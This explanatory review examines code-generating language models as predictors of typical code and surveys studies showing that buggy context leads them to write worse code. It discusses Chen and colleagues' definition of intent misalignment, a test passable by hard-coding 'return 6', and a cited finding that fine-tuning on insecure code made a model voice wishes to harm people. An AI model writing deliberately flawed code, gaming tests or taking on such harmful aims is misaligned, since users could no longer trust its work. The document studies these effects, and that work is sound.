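# Code-generating language models as predictors of typical code, and when their output matches what the user wants

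## What does it mean to say that a code model predicts the next token?

A code-generating language model is a neural network that takes text as input and writes program code. Programmers use it to complete a half-written line, to turn an English description into a function, or, with coding agents, to change many files of an existing project. In each case, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a small piece of text, given all the text before it. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

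Developers first train these models solely to predict what comes next in large collections of existing text and code. This training suggests that a model's output is a likely continuation of the text before it, given the code in its training data. We call this the prediction view. If it is right, the output serves users when the code they want is the code that usually appears in such a place, and fails them when the two differ. To test this view, we need to be precise about what the model predicts and what "usual" and "wanted" mean.

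### Tokens, probabilities and the training loss

A token is a small piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts all text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They started with a tokenizer made for ordinary prose, which handled indentation badly. They then added tokens for runs of whitespace, which let them represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens.

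Everything the model reads before it writes is its context: instructions, surrounding code, comments, other files, earlier turns of a conversation. For a program made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The equation holds for any sequence, so a model that predicts only one token at a time implicitly assigns a probability to every possible program. When a request precedes the program, each factor also depends on the request.

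Take this short Python function:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Suppose the text so far ends at `return`, and a model assigns a probability of 0.80 to the token `sum`, 0.15 to `np` (the usual short name for the numerical library NumPy) and 0.05 to `statistics`, a module in Python's standard library. These numbers are invented, and a real model spreads some probability over its whole vocabulary. If the next token is `sum`, then `(xs)` almost certainly follows. The model then assigns 0.90 to the division sign and, after that, 0.95 to `len`. If we treat the other tokens as certain, the completion `sum(xs) / len(xs)` has a probability of 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.68. If the first token had been `np` instead, the likely continuation would have been `.mean(xs)`, so one early token can determine most of what follows.

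The training text comes from existing files, so the correct next token is already known. The loss for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token in the file. If the model gave `sum` a probability of 0.80 and `np` 0.15, the loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.22 if the file reads `sum` and 1.90 if it reads `np`. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy, and training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. For example, if 80% of the files that begin this way continue with `sum`, the best probability to give `sum` is 0.80. Most of what users type doesn't appear in any training file, so the model has to extrapolate from similar contexts, and its output need not copy existing code. The loss doesn't measure whether the code runs or helped anyone.

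*Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports losses near 0.25 per token on a company's internal production code, for models of up to a few billion parameters trained on public code. If the losses were computed with natural logarithms, as is customary, the models gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 0.78.

A model trained only to predict the next token is a base model. Post-training trains it further on chosen examples, human preferences, or automatic rewards such as passed tests, which shifts its probabilities away from those of the base model. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) describes next-token training, often followed by reinforcement learning, as the recipe for most current models.

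### From probabilities to code

A list of probabilities is not yet a program. The simplest way to get one is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, gives the same output every time. The usual alternative draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, give the formula. If z(t) is the model's raw score for token t, and T is the temperature, then

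P_T(t) = exp(z(t)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(tⱼ)/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. In the example above, T = 0.5 turns 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 into about 0.96, 0.03 and less than 0.01, while T = 2 turns them into 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. Greedy decoding is the limit at T = 0. Many systems also cut off the tail. Chen and colleagues used nucleus sampling at 0.95, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.95; here that would rule out `statistics` altogether.

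Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, does not always find the most probable program. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a program with probability 0.18, although the best program starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by extending several partial programs at once. "The most likely code" is therefore slightly ambiguous, because it can mean the code built from the most likely token at each step or the program that is most likely as a whole.

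The effect of temperature depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. The standard measure for a single attempt is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one try, as judged by automatic tests. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k tries passes. To estimate these, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1 this is c/n. On HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a hundred tries help only if they differ.

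Orly and colleagues tested four open models on individual problems, typically drawing 1,500 samples at each of 16 or more temperatures. The chance of solving a problem nearly always had a single peak. It was either highest at temperature zero and fell as the temperature increased, or it started at 0%, rose to a maximum at some positive temperature and then fell.

Temperature seems to matter less for the stronger commercial models of 2026. *3DCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code that builds three-dimensional objects, found that the results of Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro were indistinguishable at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0, and worst at 2.0. Style also changes little with temperature. *Token Signatures of Code* (2026) reports that a classifier could not distinguish between code a Grok model wrote at different temperatures from 0.3 to 1, though it had some success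 with a Claude model when the temperatures were far apart. These are only two tests, but their results would fit models whose probabilities are already so concentrated that moderate changes in temperature rarely affect which token is chosen.

### Why code suits prediction

Researchers measured the predictability of code long before these models existed. Their measure is surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a token's probability, expressed in bits. A token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further bit halves the probability. In the example, `sum` has a surprisal of 0.3 bits and `np` has a surprisal of 2.7 bits. Cross-entropy is average surprisal, apart from the base of the logarithm.

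Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) argued in *On the Naturalness of Software* that programming languages permit great variety but that the programs people write are "mostly simple and rather repetitive". Anyone who sees `for(i=0;i<10` can guess that `;i++){` comes next. They tested the idea with n-gram models, which predict a token from the few tokens before it by counting how often each sequence occurs in a text. Cross-entropy, which is lower when a model predicts better, levelled off a little under 8 bits per token on English prose. On ten Java projects it was far lower, under 2 bits in some cases. They also trained a model on each project and tested it on the other nine. Each model did better on unseen parts of its own project than on the other projects, so part of the regularity comes from the project rather than from Java, and code that is typical in one project may be unusual in another.

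Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, used three kinds of language model to compare the predictability of Java, C, Clojure, Ruby and Haskell with that of English, German and Spanish. All five programming languages were more predictable than the natural languages under each model. The difference from English was about 2 bits per token for Haskell under the simplest model, and more than 5 for Java under a model that also tracked local repetition.

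Studies disagree about how much of code's repetitiveness comes from syntax such as brackets and semicolons. Casalnuovo's team removed keywords and punctuation from the code and the corresponding function words from the English, and still found code more repetitive. *Natural Software Revisited* (Rahman, Palani and Rigby, 2019) found that without syntax tokens, code was only slightly more predictable than English, and that technical English from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow was about as repetitive as code. The results probably differ because of what each team removed, and whether they removed it from the code, the English or both. A code model has to write the syntax too, so the figures that include syntax are the relevant ones. But they overstate how well the model predicts harder tokens, because easy tokens lower the average surprisal. *EARL* (2025), a paper on generated hardware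 designs, measured entropy, which is the surprisal expected at a position before the token is drawn. It found that entropy was near zero at tokens such as `end` and high at conditional branches, which determine how the circuit behaves.

Luo and colleagues found the same general pattern in neural models, with lower loss on code than on natural language across most sizes of model and dataset, measured on a separate validation set for each. In another paper also titled *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared seven programming languages and estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size. The remaining loss was lowest for C# and highest for Python, which they attribute to Python's looser typing and more varied idioms. These estimates depend on the formula fitted to the data, and the formula that best fit Luo's data implies a remaining loss of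 zero, so the ranking is more reliable than the values.

*Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) suggests that programmers write repetitively, even when the language allows alternatives, because they choose forms that other readers will recognise. For example, `i = i + 1` and `i = 1 + i` do the same thing, but most people would write only the first. When the researchers swapped the two sides of additions and multiplications in Java code, a simple model assigned the originals about 1.7 times the probability of the swapped versions. In a survey, programmers had a weak preference for the versions the model rated more probable, choosing them 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

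### Typical, correct, intended, expected

Code is typical if it is probable, given the context, under the distribution of the model's training code. Typicality is the only one of the four properties that next-token training addresses directly.

Code is functionally correct if it does what the specification requires when it runs. The specification is the part of the user's wishes that someone wrote down, in words, examples or tests. Chen and colleagues judged Codex by tests because many different programs satisfy any one specification, and comparing its output with a single reference solution would reject most of them. Code is intended if both its behavior and the code itself are what the user wants, whether or not the user said so. Code is expected if the user, or another person in a stated role, foresaw it.

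The properties overlap in practice. Buggy lines, for instance, are on average less predictable than sound ones, according to earlier work that *CodeBERT-nt* (2022) cites. But each can be present without the others:

| Request | Code | Where the properties part |
|---|---|---|
| Search a sorted Java array of any length | `int mid = (lo + hi) / 2;` | Typical, and what most programmers would expect, but incorrect and unintended: with more than about a billion items the sum can overflow to a negative number |
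| Add one to a counter | `i = 1 + i` | Correct, and intended if only the result matters, but neither typical nor expected |
| Sort names; the only example given turns Bo, Al into Al, Bo | `return sorted(names)` | Typical and correct, but unintended if the user wants capitals ignored: Python puts "Zoe" before "adam" |
| Compute a rectangle's area; the user's test wrongly demands `area(2, 3) == 5` | `return w * h` | Typical and intended, but incorrect by the written specification |
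| Return the three largest numbers in a list | `return heapq.nlargest(3, xs)` | Typical, correct and intended, but unexpected by a user who had sorting in mind |
| Store a price, at a firm with its own money type | `price = Cents(1999)` | Intended and expected, but not typical if nothing in the context mentions `Cents` |

Whether the line in the last row is typical depends on the context. If the model is also given three of the firm's other files, the line may become typical.

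"Unexpected code" can mean three things that are easy to confuse. The code can be improbable given human practice, like `i = 1 + i`. It can be unforeseen by the user, like `heapq.nlargest`, even though many other programmers write it. Or it can be unforeseen by whoever wrote the tests. Suppose a task asks for any two numbers from the list 1, 2, 3, 4 that add up to 5, but the test accepts only 1 and 4. A program that returns 2 and 3 does the task correctly but fails the test. A test can also pass code that doesn't do the task. If the only test of an area function is `area(2, 3) == 6`, then `return 6` passes without computing an area. A language model trained on human code can be used to measure the first kind of unexpectedness, since its surprisal is roughly a measure of how improbable code is given human practice. Finding out what a user or test author foresaw requires other evidence.

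## What does the prediction view say about whether code will match the user's intent?

In an appendix to the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues asked whether a model trained to predict text does what its user wants. Earlier researchers had called a model "intent aligned" if it intends to do what the user wants. This definition is hard to apply to a neural network, which may not intend anything. But they argued that Codex, given its training objective, is more like something "trying" to continue the prompt than something "trying" to help the user.

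They therefore expected the model to continue confused, insecure or biased code with more of the same, even if it could write better, and to produce some flaws even after fairly good prompts. In the main text, they go further and claim that Codex will write code "as similar as possible to its training distribution". Taken literally, this is too strong, and in the appendix they write more carefully of matching or generalising the training distribution.

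### When bad code counts as misalignment

Suppose a user would prefer a correct function (A), and the model writes a buggy one (B). By Chen's definition, the model is intent misaligned if two further conditions hold:

- (a) it is capable of writing A instead;
- (b) it is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

If condition (a) fails, the model is incompetent. For example, one request told Codex to add 3 to `y`, subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, and return the product of four numbers. Codex left `w` unchanged and multiplied only two of the numbers. When the researchers chained simple string operations, each additional operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. If nothing can get the model to do better on such requests, its failures are not misalignment.

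A model can be capable of a task even when it doesn't normally show it. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable if it passes either of two tests. The first is met if someone can get the model to do the task by changing the prompt, fine-tuning the model (training it further) on much less data than it was originally trained on, altering its internals, or using another technique that draws out an existing ability without adding a new one. The second is met if the model can do another task that requires the ability to do this one. For instance, a model that reliably corrects off-by-one errors in other people's functions must be able to tell the wrong version from the right one.

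Condition (a) is easy to meet because a model counts as capable of writing correct code if a different prompt gets it to do so. If it writes a correct function after clean code and a buggy one after buggy code, it meets the condition. Whether it counts as misaligned therefore depends largely on condition (b). A file full of buggy functions might belong to a lecturer who is preparing a debugging exercise and wants the next function to be buggy too. A model that couldn't distinguish this lecturer from someone who wants working software would not be misaligned under this definition. In their evaluation, Chen and colleagues added an instruction to write correct code to some prompts, and assumed that fine-tuning could easily teach the model to detect that instruction. The assumption is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also concede in a footnote that the definition has "various problems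 and subtleties".

A model may also write bad code after bad code simply because it has rarely seen anything like the prompt, in which case it isn't capable of writing good code after such a prompt. Chen and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because their training data came from GitHub, which contains plenty of poor code. They had also chosen common kinds of bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, that usually let the code run but make it return a wrong answer. A more direct test would compare the effect of buggy code in the prompt with that of correct code that is equally improbable, perhaps because of odd names and formatting. If both make the model's code equally worse, the cause is probably the strangeness of the prompt rather than the bugs.

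### Predicting the author

Programmers differ in skill, style and purpose, so the first lines of a file contain evidence about who wrote it. A model can lower its training loss by using that evidence to predict the rest. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. About a third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. At the fifth token of an article, a linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set the initial state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

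The same reasoning applies to bugs. In an invented population, 70% of authors are careful, and 5% of their functions contain a bug. The other 30% are careless, and 40% of their functions contain a bug. Each file has one author, and given the author, bugs occur independently. The best prediction for the next function is then

P(bug | context) = P(careful | context) × 0.05 + P(careless | context) × 0.40

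With no context, this is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.155, or 15.5%. Now suppose the file already contains three clean functions. A careful author writes three clean functions in a row with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, and a careless one with probability 0.60³ = 0.216. Bayes' rule multiplies these by the initial shares of authors and rescales:

P(careful | three clean) = (0.70 × 0.857) / (0.70 × 0.857 + 0.30 × 0.216) = 0.903

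The predicted bug rate falls to 8.4%. If all three functions are buggy instead, the probability of seeing this is 0.05³ = 0.000125 for a careful author and 0.40³ = 0.064 for a careless one. The author is then almost certainly careless, and the predicted bug rate rises to 39.8%.

| Functions already in the file | Probability that the author is careless | Predicted bug rate of the next function |
|---|---|---|
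| None | 30.0% | 15.5% |
| One clean | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Three clean | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| One buggy | 77.4% | 32.1% |
| Three buggy | 99.5% | 39.8% |

A model too weak to learn anything about the author from the context predicts a 15.5% chance of a bug in every row. A model that makes the inference perfectly predicts a chance 31.4 percentage points higher for the buggy file than for the clean one. In files that begin with three buggy functions, this second model's average loss on whether the next function is buggy is 0.67, compared with 0.84 for the weaker model, so training favours it. But a user with three buggy functions usually doesn't want a fourth, and the better predictor writes bugs for this user more than twice as often as the weaker one. A user with a clean file gets fewer bugs from the better predictor. Chen and colleagues also expected the problem to persist or get worse with scale,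 but they inferred this from their own results, in which the gap between the code Codex wrote after buggy prompts and the code it could write grew with model size.

In the example, the predicted bug rate after three clean functions is 8.4%. This is above the careful authors' 5% because careless authors sometimes write three clean functions in a row, and it fits the expectation that some flaws will follow even good prompts. Buggy context can't raise the rate above the careless authors' 40%, so a model that did worse than that would need a different explanation. The model's own output becomes part of its context, so a bug in its first function raises the predicted rate for the second to 32.1%.

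The prediction view also suggests why telling a model to write correct code might not help much: a pure predictor treats the instruction as more evidence about the file. After three buggy functions, the odds are about 219 to 1 that the author is careless. Suppose careful authors are ten times as likely as careless ones to write a comment asking for correct code. Adding the comment reduces the odds to about 22 to 1, and the bug rate only falls from 39.8% to 38.5%. Such comments would have a large effect only if correct code followed them in the training data, even in files that were buggy up to that point. One remedy that Chen and colleagues suggest is to label training files by quality and then put the "high quality" label in the prompt, which would supply stronger evidence.

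All these figures assume that the model samples in proportion to its probabilities. Lower temperatures should shrink the effect when even careless authors are more likely to write correct code than buggy code. If a single token decides whether the function is buggy, a temperature of 0.2 reduces a 39.8% chance of a bug to about 11% and an 8.4% chance to almost nothing.

Better predictors have given worse answers to some factual questions. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a generic prompt, larger models were wrong more often than smaller ones. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories cut it to below 20%. So the models could give some true answers that they didn't give by default, which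 is what condition (a) requires. They still got 42% wrong with the Professor Smith prompt, and the experiment doesn't show whether those errors came from misalignment or ignorance.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) generalize this argument in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Instead of two types of author, they assume a hidden "concept" that governs each document, and they average the predictions from all concepts, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. They prove that, under certain conditions, the right concept comes to dominate this average as the number of examples grows, even though a prompt made of separate examples looks unlike any training document. The main condition is that the examples distinguish the right concept from the others clearly enough to outweigh this mismatch. In experiments on a small artificial dataset, larger models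 made better use of examples than smaller ones with the same training loss. If this holds for code, a model's average loss doesn't fully determine how strongly it will react to bad context.

### Four predictions about code

The first prediction follows from the example. A model will write more flawed code after flawed context than after sound context, and this difference will grow as models get better at inferring what kind of author wrote the context.

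The second is that models will tend to miss correct answers that are rare. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derive it from Bayes' rule, which for code reads

P(code | request) ∝ P(request | code) × P(code)

In the prediction view, the probability a model gives to a piece of code depends on how well the request fits the code and how common the code is in general. Suppose a user wants numbers rounded to the nearest integer, with halves always rounded up. Python's `round(x)` is wrong because it turns 2.5 into 2, while `math.floor(x + 0.5)` gives 3. If `round(x)` is 19 times as common in training code, and the model estimates that the request fits the `math.floor` version ten times as well, it gives that version a probability of only 34%, compared with 91% if the two were equally common. In principle, frequency shouldn't matter when only one answer is right, but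 it still affects the output because no model estimates the fit perfectly.

Unlike the first problem, this one should shrink as models improve. A model that estimated the fit at a hundred to one would give the rare version a probability of 84%. Better models should become more sensitive to the quality of the surrounding code and less likely to miss a rare answer that the request clearly calls for, so the prediction view doesn't imply that they are worse overall.

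The third prediction is that when a request leaves something out, the model should fill the gap with the reading most common in similar training files. Suppose 80% of programmers who write "sort the names" want capitals to come first, as in Python's default sort, and 20% want capitalization ignored. If users want the two readings in the same proportions, greedy decoding satisfies 80% of them and fails the same 20% every time. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities satisfies only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Asking the user would be better than either, but source files rarely contain questions to the reader, so a base model completing a file should rarely ask one.

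The fourth prediction is that correct but unusual code appears when something makes it likely. The context can do this, as when a firm's other files all use its own money type. Post-training can also do it, by changing the probabilities themselves. Selection among many attempts can give the user a correct solution even when the model gives that solution a low probability. If a model writes a certain solution once in a hundred tries on average, a hundred tries have a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and a test can then pick it out.

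| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Flawed context brings flawed code | A base model that can tell buggy from clean code writes equally good code after both, or equally improbable but correct context does as much damage as bugs |
| Rare correct answers are missed | On equally difficult tasks, success doesn't depend on how common the correct code is |
| Gaps in a request are filled with the common reading | A base model's choices don't follow the frequency of the readings in similar training code |
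| Correct but unusual code needs context, post-training or selection to make it likely | A base model, with an ordinary prompt and a single attempt, regularly writes correct code that people rarely write in that place |

Most of these tests compare two conditions. McCoy and colleagues also make only comparative claims. They predict that some tasks will be harder for language models than others, but don't claim that the models can't do the harder ones. A single bug or a single ingenious program is therefore weak evidence for or against the prediction view.

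### Objections in principle

One objection is that the training objective doesn't determine what the network learns to do internally. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, separate the problem a system has to solve from the algorithm it uses and from how the network implements that algorithm. The objective describes only the problem. It also doesn't limit what models can compute. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed that even linear next-token predictors can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, if their training data spells out the intermediate steps. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines how next-token training produces internal features that don't help to predict the immediate next token. The four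 predictions therefore also depend on what the training files contain and on how the model generalises from them.

A model might continue buggy code with more buggy code because its internal state represents a careless author, or because it copies patterns from nearby lines. Both mechanisms would lower the training loss, but they should lead to different bugs. After three off-by-one errors, copying should mostly produce more off-by-one errors, whereas inferring a careless author should produce more bugs of every kind.

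Some evidence suggests that real models represent traits of the writer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a network's internal state that correspond to character traits. In the open model OLMo-3, these directions were present after 0.22% of the initial training, and most could still steer the model's behavior after post-training. But the study covered only four traits, and character traits are not the same as carelessness in programming.

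There is also evidence against reading the Bayesian derivation literally. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether a model's predictions stay the same on average as it generates more examples, which exact inference requires when the order of the examples doesn't matter. In the invented population, the predicted bug rate after three clean functions is 8.4%. If the model then writes a fourth function itself, the predicted rate for the fifth becomes 7.2% if the fourth is clean and 21.2% if it is buggy. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average is still 8.4%, because the model's own guesses add no information about the author. In certain settings with simple artificial data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this requirement, and their predictions drifted as they generated longer sequences.

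This means the exact percentages don't describe those models, but the direction of the effects may still hold. McCoy and colleagues say they don't claim that models calculate the two factors in Bayes' rule, only that models should behave similarly to a system that does. Ku and colleagues write that an ideal solution is useful for understanding even a system that only roughly approximates it, because the deviations show what still needs explaining. The invented population could not fit exactly, because real functions in a file also depend on each other and on their order.

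Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that LLMs are more than next-token predictors because a thing's function can change. Play-Doh, for example, began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to develop it as one. They say training on human feedback similarly gives a model the function of answering questions. They also argue that next-token prediction alone can't explain why one model knows about baseball and another about baking. This second argument has little force if the explanation includes the training data, because the two models' data differ. The first is more serious, since most current models go through post-training, and the argument from Chen and colleagues concerned a model trained only to predict.

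Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, defend a version of the prediction view that is meant to apply after post-training. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the model then predicts. They cite experiments in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also made it express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but it suggests a malicious author only when the request didn't ask for insecure code.

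If they are right, the bug rates above shouldn't carry over to chat assistants unchanged. When a user pastes three buggy functions into a chat, the user is the author of those functions, but the Assistant is the author of the next one. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) similarly argues that post-training removes a base model's flexibility to adopt a personality that fits the context. Bad context should therefore do less damage after post-training, and less in a chat than in a half-finished file. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) treats this as an experimental question and asks how much of a post-trained model's behavior researchers can understand by examining its base model.

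The prediction view can also be too easy to fit to an output after the fact. If a model writes a bug in a clean file, a defender of the view can say that a variable name made careless code more likely. If the model writes an unusual algorithm, the defender can say that a comment made one more likely. Almost any output is likely given some feature of the context, so the view predicts nothing if its defenders can choose the feature after seeing the output.

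The model's own probabilities can't establish whether its code will match the user's intent. Sampling usually selects tokens with fairly high probability under the model, so a sampled program will usually consist of such tokens either way. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes next-token prediction as a way of generating text from next-token prediction as a way of training a model. Every model that writes token by token does the former, however much post-training has changed it, so this method of generation implies nothing about the code. Only training by next-token prediction connects the output to what people have written.

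Testing the view therefore requires a measure of typicality that doesn't depend on the output it is meant to explain. Researchers can count how often a construction occurs in comparable human code, calculate its surprisal under a separate model trained on such code, or ask programmers what they would write. They can also change one feature of the context, keep the task the same, and state in advance which way the result should move. Ku and colleagues note that the training data for many leading models isn't available outside the companies that built them. Researchers then have to use public code instead, and code that is rare in public may have been common in the training data.

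## Do models write worse code when the code around it is bad?

Chen and colleagues tested this on Codex by keeping the task the same and changing the code that came before it in the prompt. They used 158 HumanEval problems, each with a description, a reference solution and tests. For the first 30 in alphabetical order, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug. Each prompt contained three problems with solutions, drawn at random from those 30, followed by the description of a new problem. The three solutions were either all correct or all buggy. Other prompts contained only the new problem's description. They sampled at temperature 0.2.

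One of the buggy solutions is meant to list the planets between two given planets. It works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it assumes the first planet is the one closer to the Sun. Another is meant to sort the letters within each word of a sentence. A single wrong letter in a variable name makes it sort the letters of the whole sentence once for every word.

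Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions in the prompt than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Adding the comment "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped a little but didn't close the gap. Codex also did clearly worse with no solved problems in the prompt than with three correctly solved ones.

The first of the four predictions above, that flawed context leads to flawed code, therefore holds for Codex. The effect appears even at a low temperature, which should shrink it, so on some tasks the buggy solutions must have made an error at least about as probable as the correct code. The result without solved problems is weaker evidence. Clean code may have led the model to infer a better author, but three worked examples also show what a finished answer looks like, which could help whatever their quality. The comparison between buggy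 and correct solutions avoids this problem because both show the same format.

The growing gap could mean that larger models are better at inferring from buggy code that its author is careless, or only that they solve more problems to begin with. Suppose a small model solves 10% of problems after clean code and 8% after buggy code, while a large one solves 30% and 24%. The gap triples from 2 to 6 percentage points, but both models solve a fifth fewer problems after buggy code.

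Some of the bugs were also obvious. A third solution in the same sample prompt, which should return prime numbers, ends with `return x if is_prime(x)`. This is a syntax error because it has no `else`, and a file that contains it can't run. Such lines must be rarer in public code than off-by-one errors, so some of the decline in code quality may come from how unusual the prompt is rather than from the bugs.

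### When the unfinished function contains the bug

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put a bug in the function that the model had to finish. They took correct HumanEval solutions and replaced an operator with its opposite, such as a plus with a minus. They kept the change if it made the program fail a test, and cut the program off at a later line, which gave 1,896 cases. The model read the task description and the first part of the program and wrote the rest. For more realistic bugs, they used pairs of programming contest submissions by the same person, the first rejected and the second accepted. The model had to finish the first half of one or the other, and the two halves differed by at most 20 characters.

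They tested two families of open models, CodeGen and InCoder. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Model | Inserted bugs: sound start | Inserted bugs: buggy start | Inserted bugs: no start | Contest bugs: sound start | Contest bugs: buggy start | Contest bugs: no start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 43.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 27.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| CodeGen 2B | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 37.8 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
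| InCoder 1B | 41.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 24.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| InCoder 6B | 50.6 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 32.3 | 1.8 | 6.4 |

A single wrong operator in the partial code reduced the models' pass@1 from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. Every model did better with no partial code than with buggy partial code.

This drop is much larger than imitating a careless author could explain, and most of it has another cause. One of the tasks is to report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. If the partial code subtracts each transaction instead of adding it, the usual ending, which checks for a balance below zero, gives the wrong answer. The model could still get the right answer by checking for a balance above zero, but few people would write that. Dinh and colleagues inspected the larger CodeGen model's output and found that in 90% of cases its common completions were the same whether or not the partial code contained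 the bug. They had kept only bugs that broke the original ending, so a model that wrote that ending was certain to fail.

These endings would have been right if the line before them had been right, so they weren't bad code in themselves. They are what a predictor of human code should write. A programmer who types a minus by mistake usually doesn't notice and carries on as if it were a plus, so files with this slip tend to continue normally. The result supports the view that models write typical code, but not the view that they infer a careless author, because that inference would lead to new mistakes in the ending.

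In the remaining failures, the model often changed its ending but still didn't work around the bug. Occasionally it did work around the bug. In one case, where `==` had replaced `!=`, it used a `continue` statement to skip the affected step, which produced a correct program that worked differently from the reference solution.

Part of the problem is that a completion model can only add to the end of the text. When the researchers deleted the partial code, the larger CodeGen model solved 9.3% of the problems instead of 3.1%, so it could solve some of them from the description alone. They also tried to repair the faulty line before completing the program. To find it, they compared the probability of each token in the partial code with that of the token the model considered most likely there, and picked the line with the largest difference. A second model then rewrote that line. This raised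 pass@1 to 24.9% on inserted bugs, but only to 7.2% on contest bugs. So the probabilities contain some information about where the bug is, even though the model makes little use of it in ordinary completion. The repair also sometimes changed correct code, which lowered pass@1 from 54.9% to 49.6% when the partial code had no bug.

A growing gap is also hard to interpret, because the larger models in the table lost more percentage points to bugs but kept a larger share of their successes. On inserted bugs, the gap between sound and buggy starts was 42.3 percentage points for the smaller CodeGen model and 51.8 for the larger one, but the smaller model kept only 1.6% of its successes after a bug, while the larger kept 5.6%. The same pattern holds for InCoder, and for both families on contest bugs.

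### Lines that people got wrong

Two other studies that often come up in this discussion give a model the code before a line that a programmer once got wrong, and test whether the model makes the same mistake. Neither study puts flawed code in the context.

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested code models on Java bugs that developers had fixed by changing a single statement, such as one that named the wrong variable or called the wrong method. They removed duplicates and any bug whose fix came with other changes, so that the code before the changed statement was the same for the bug and the fix. This left 16,899 cases. The larger Codex model, Davinci, reproduced the known bug 4,452 times and the known fix 2,267 times, a ratio of 1.96. The ratio for the other models ranged from 1.30 to 2.10.

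In the remaining 10,180 cases, Davinci's output matched neither version. The researchers checked a random sample of 401 of these outputs by hand and judged about 90% wrong, 5% equivalent to the fix and 3% equivalent to the bug. Counting only exact matches therefore misses few correct answers, but most of Davinci's errors weren't copies of the original human bug.

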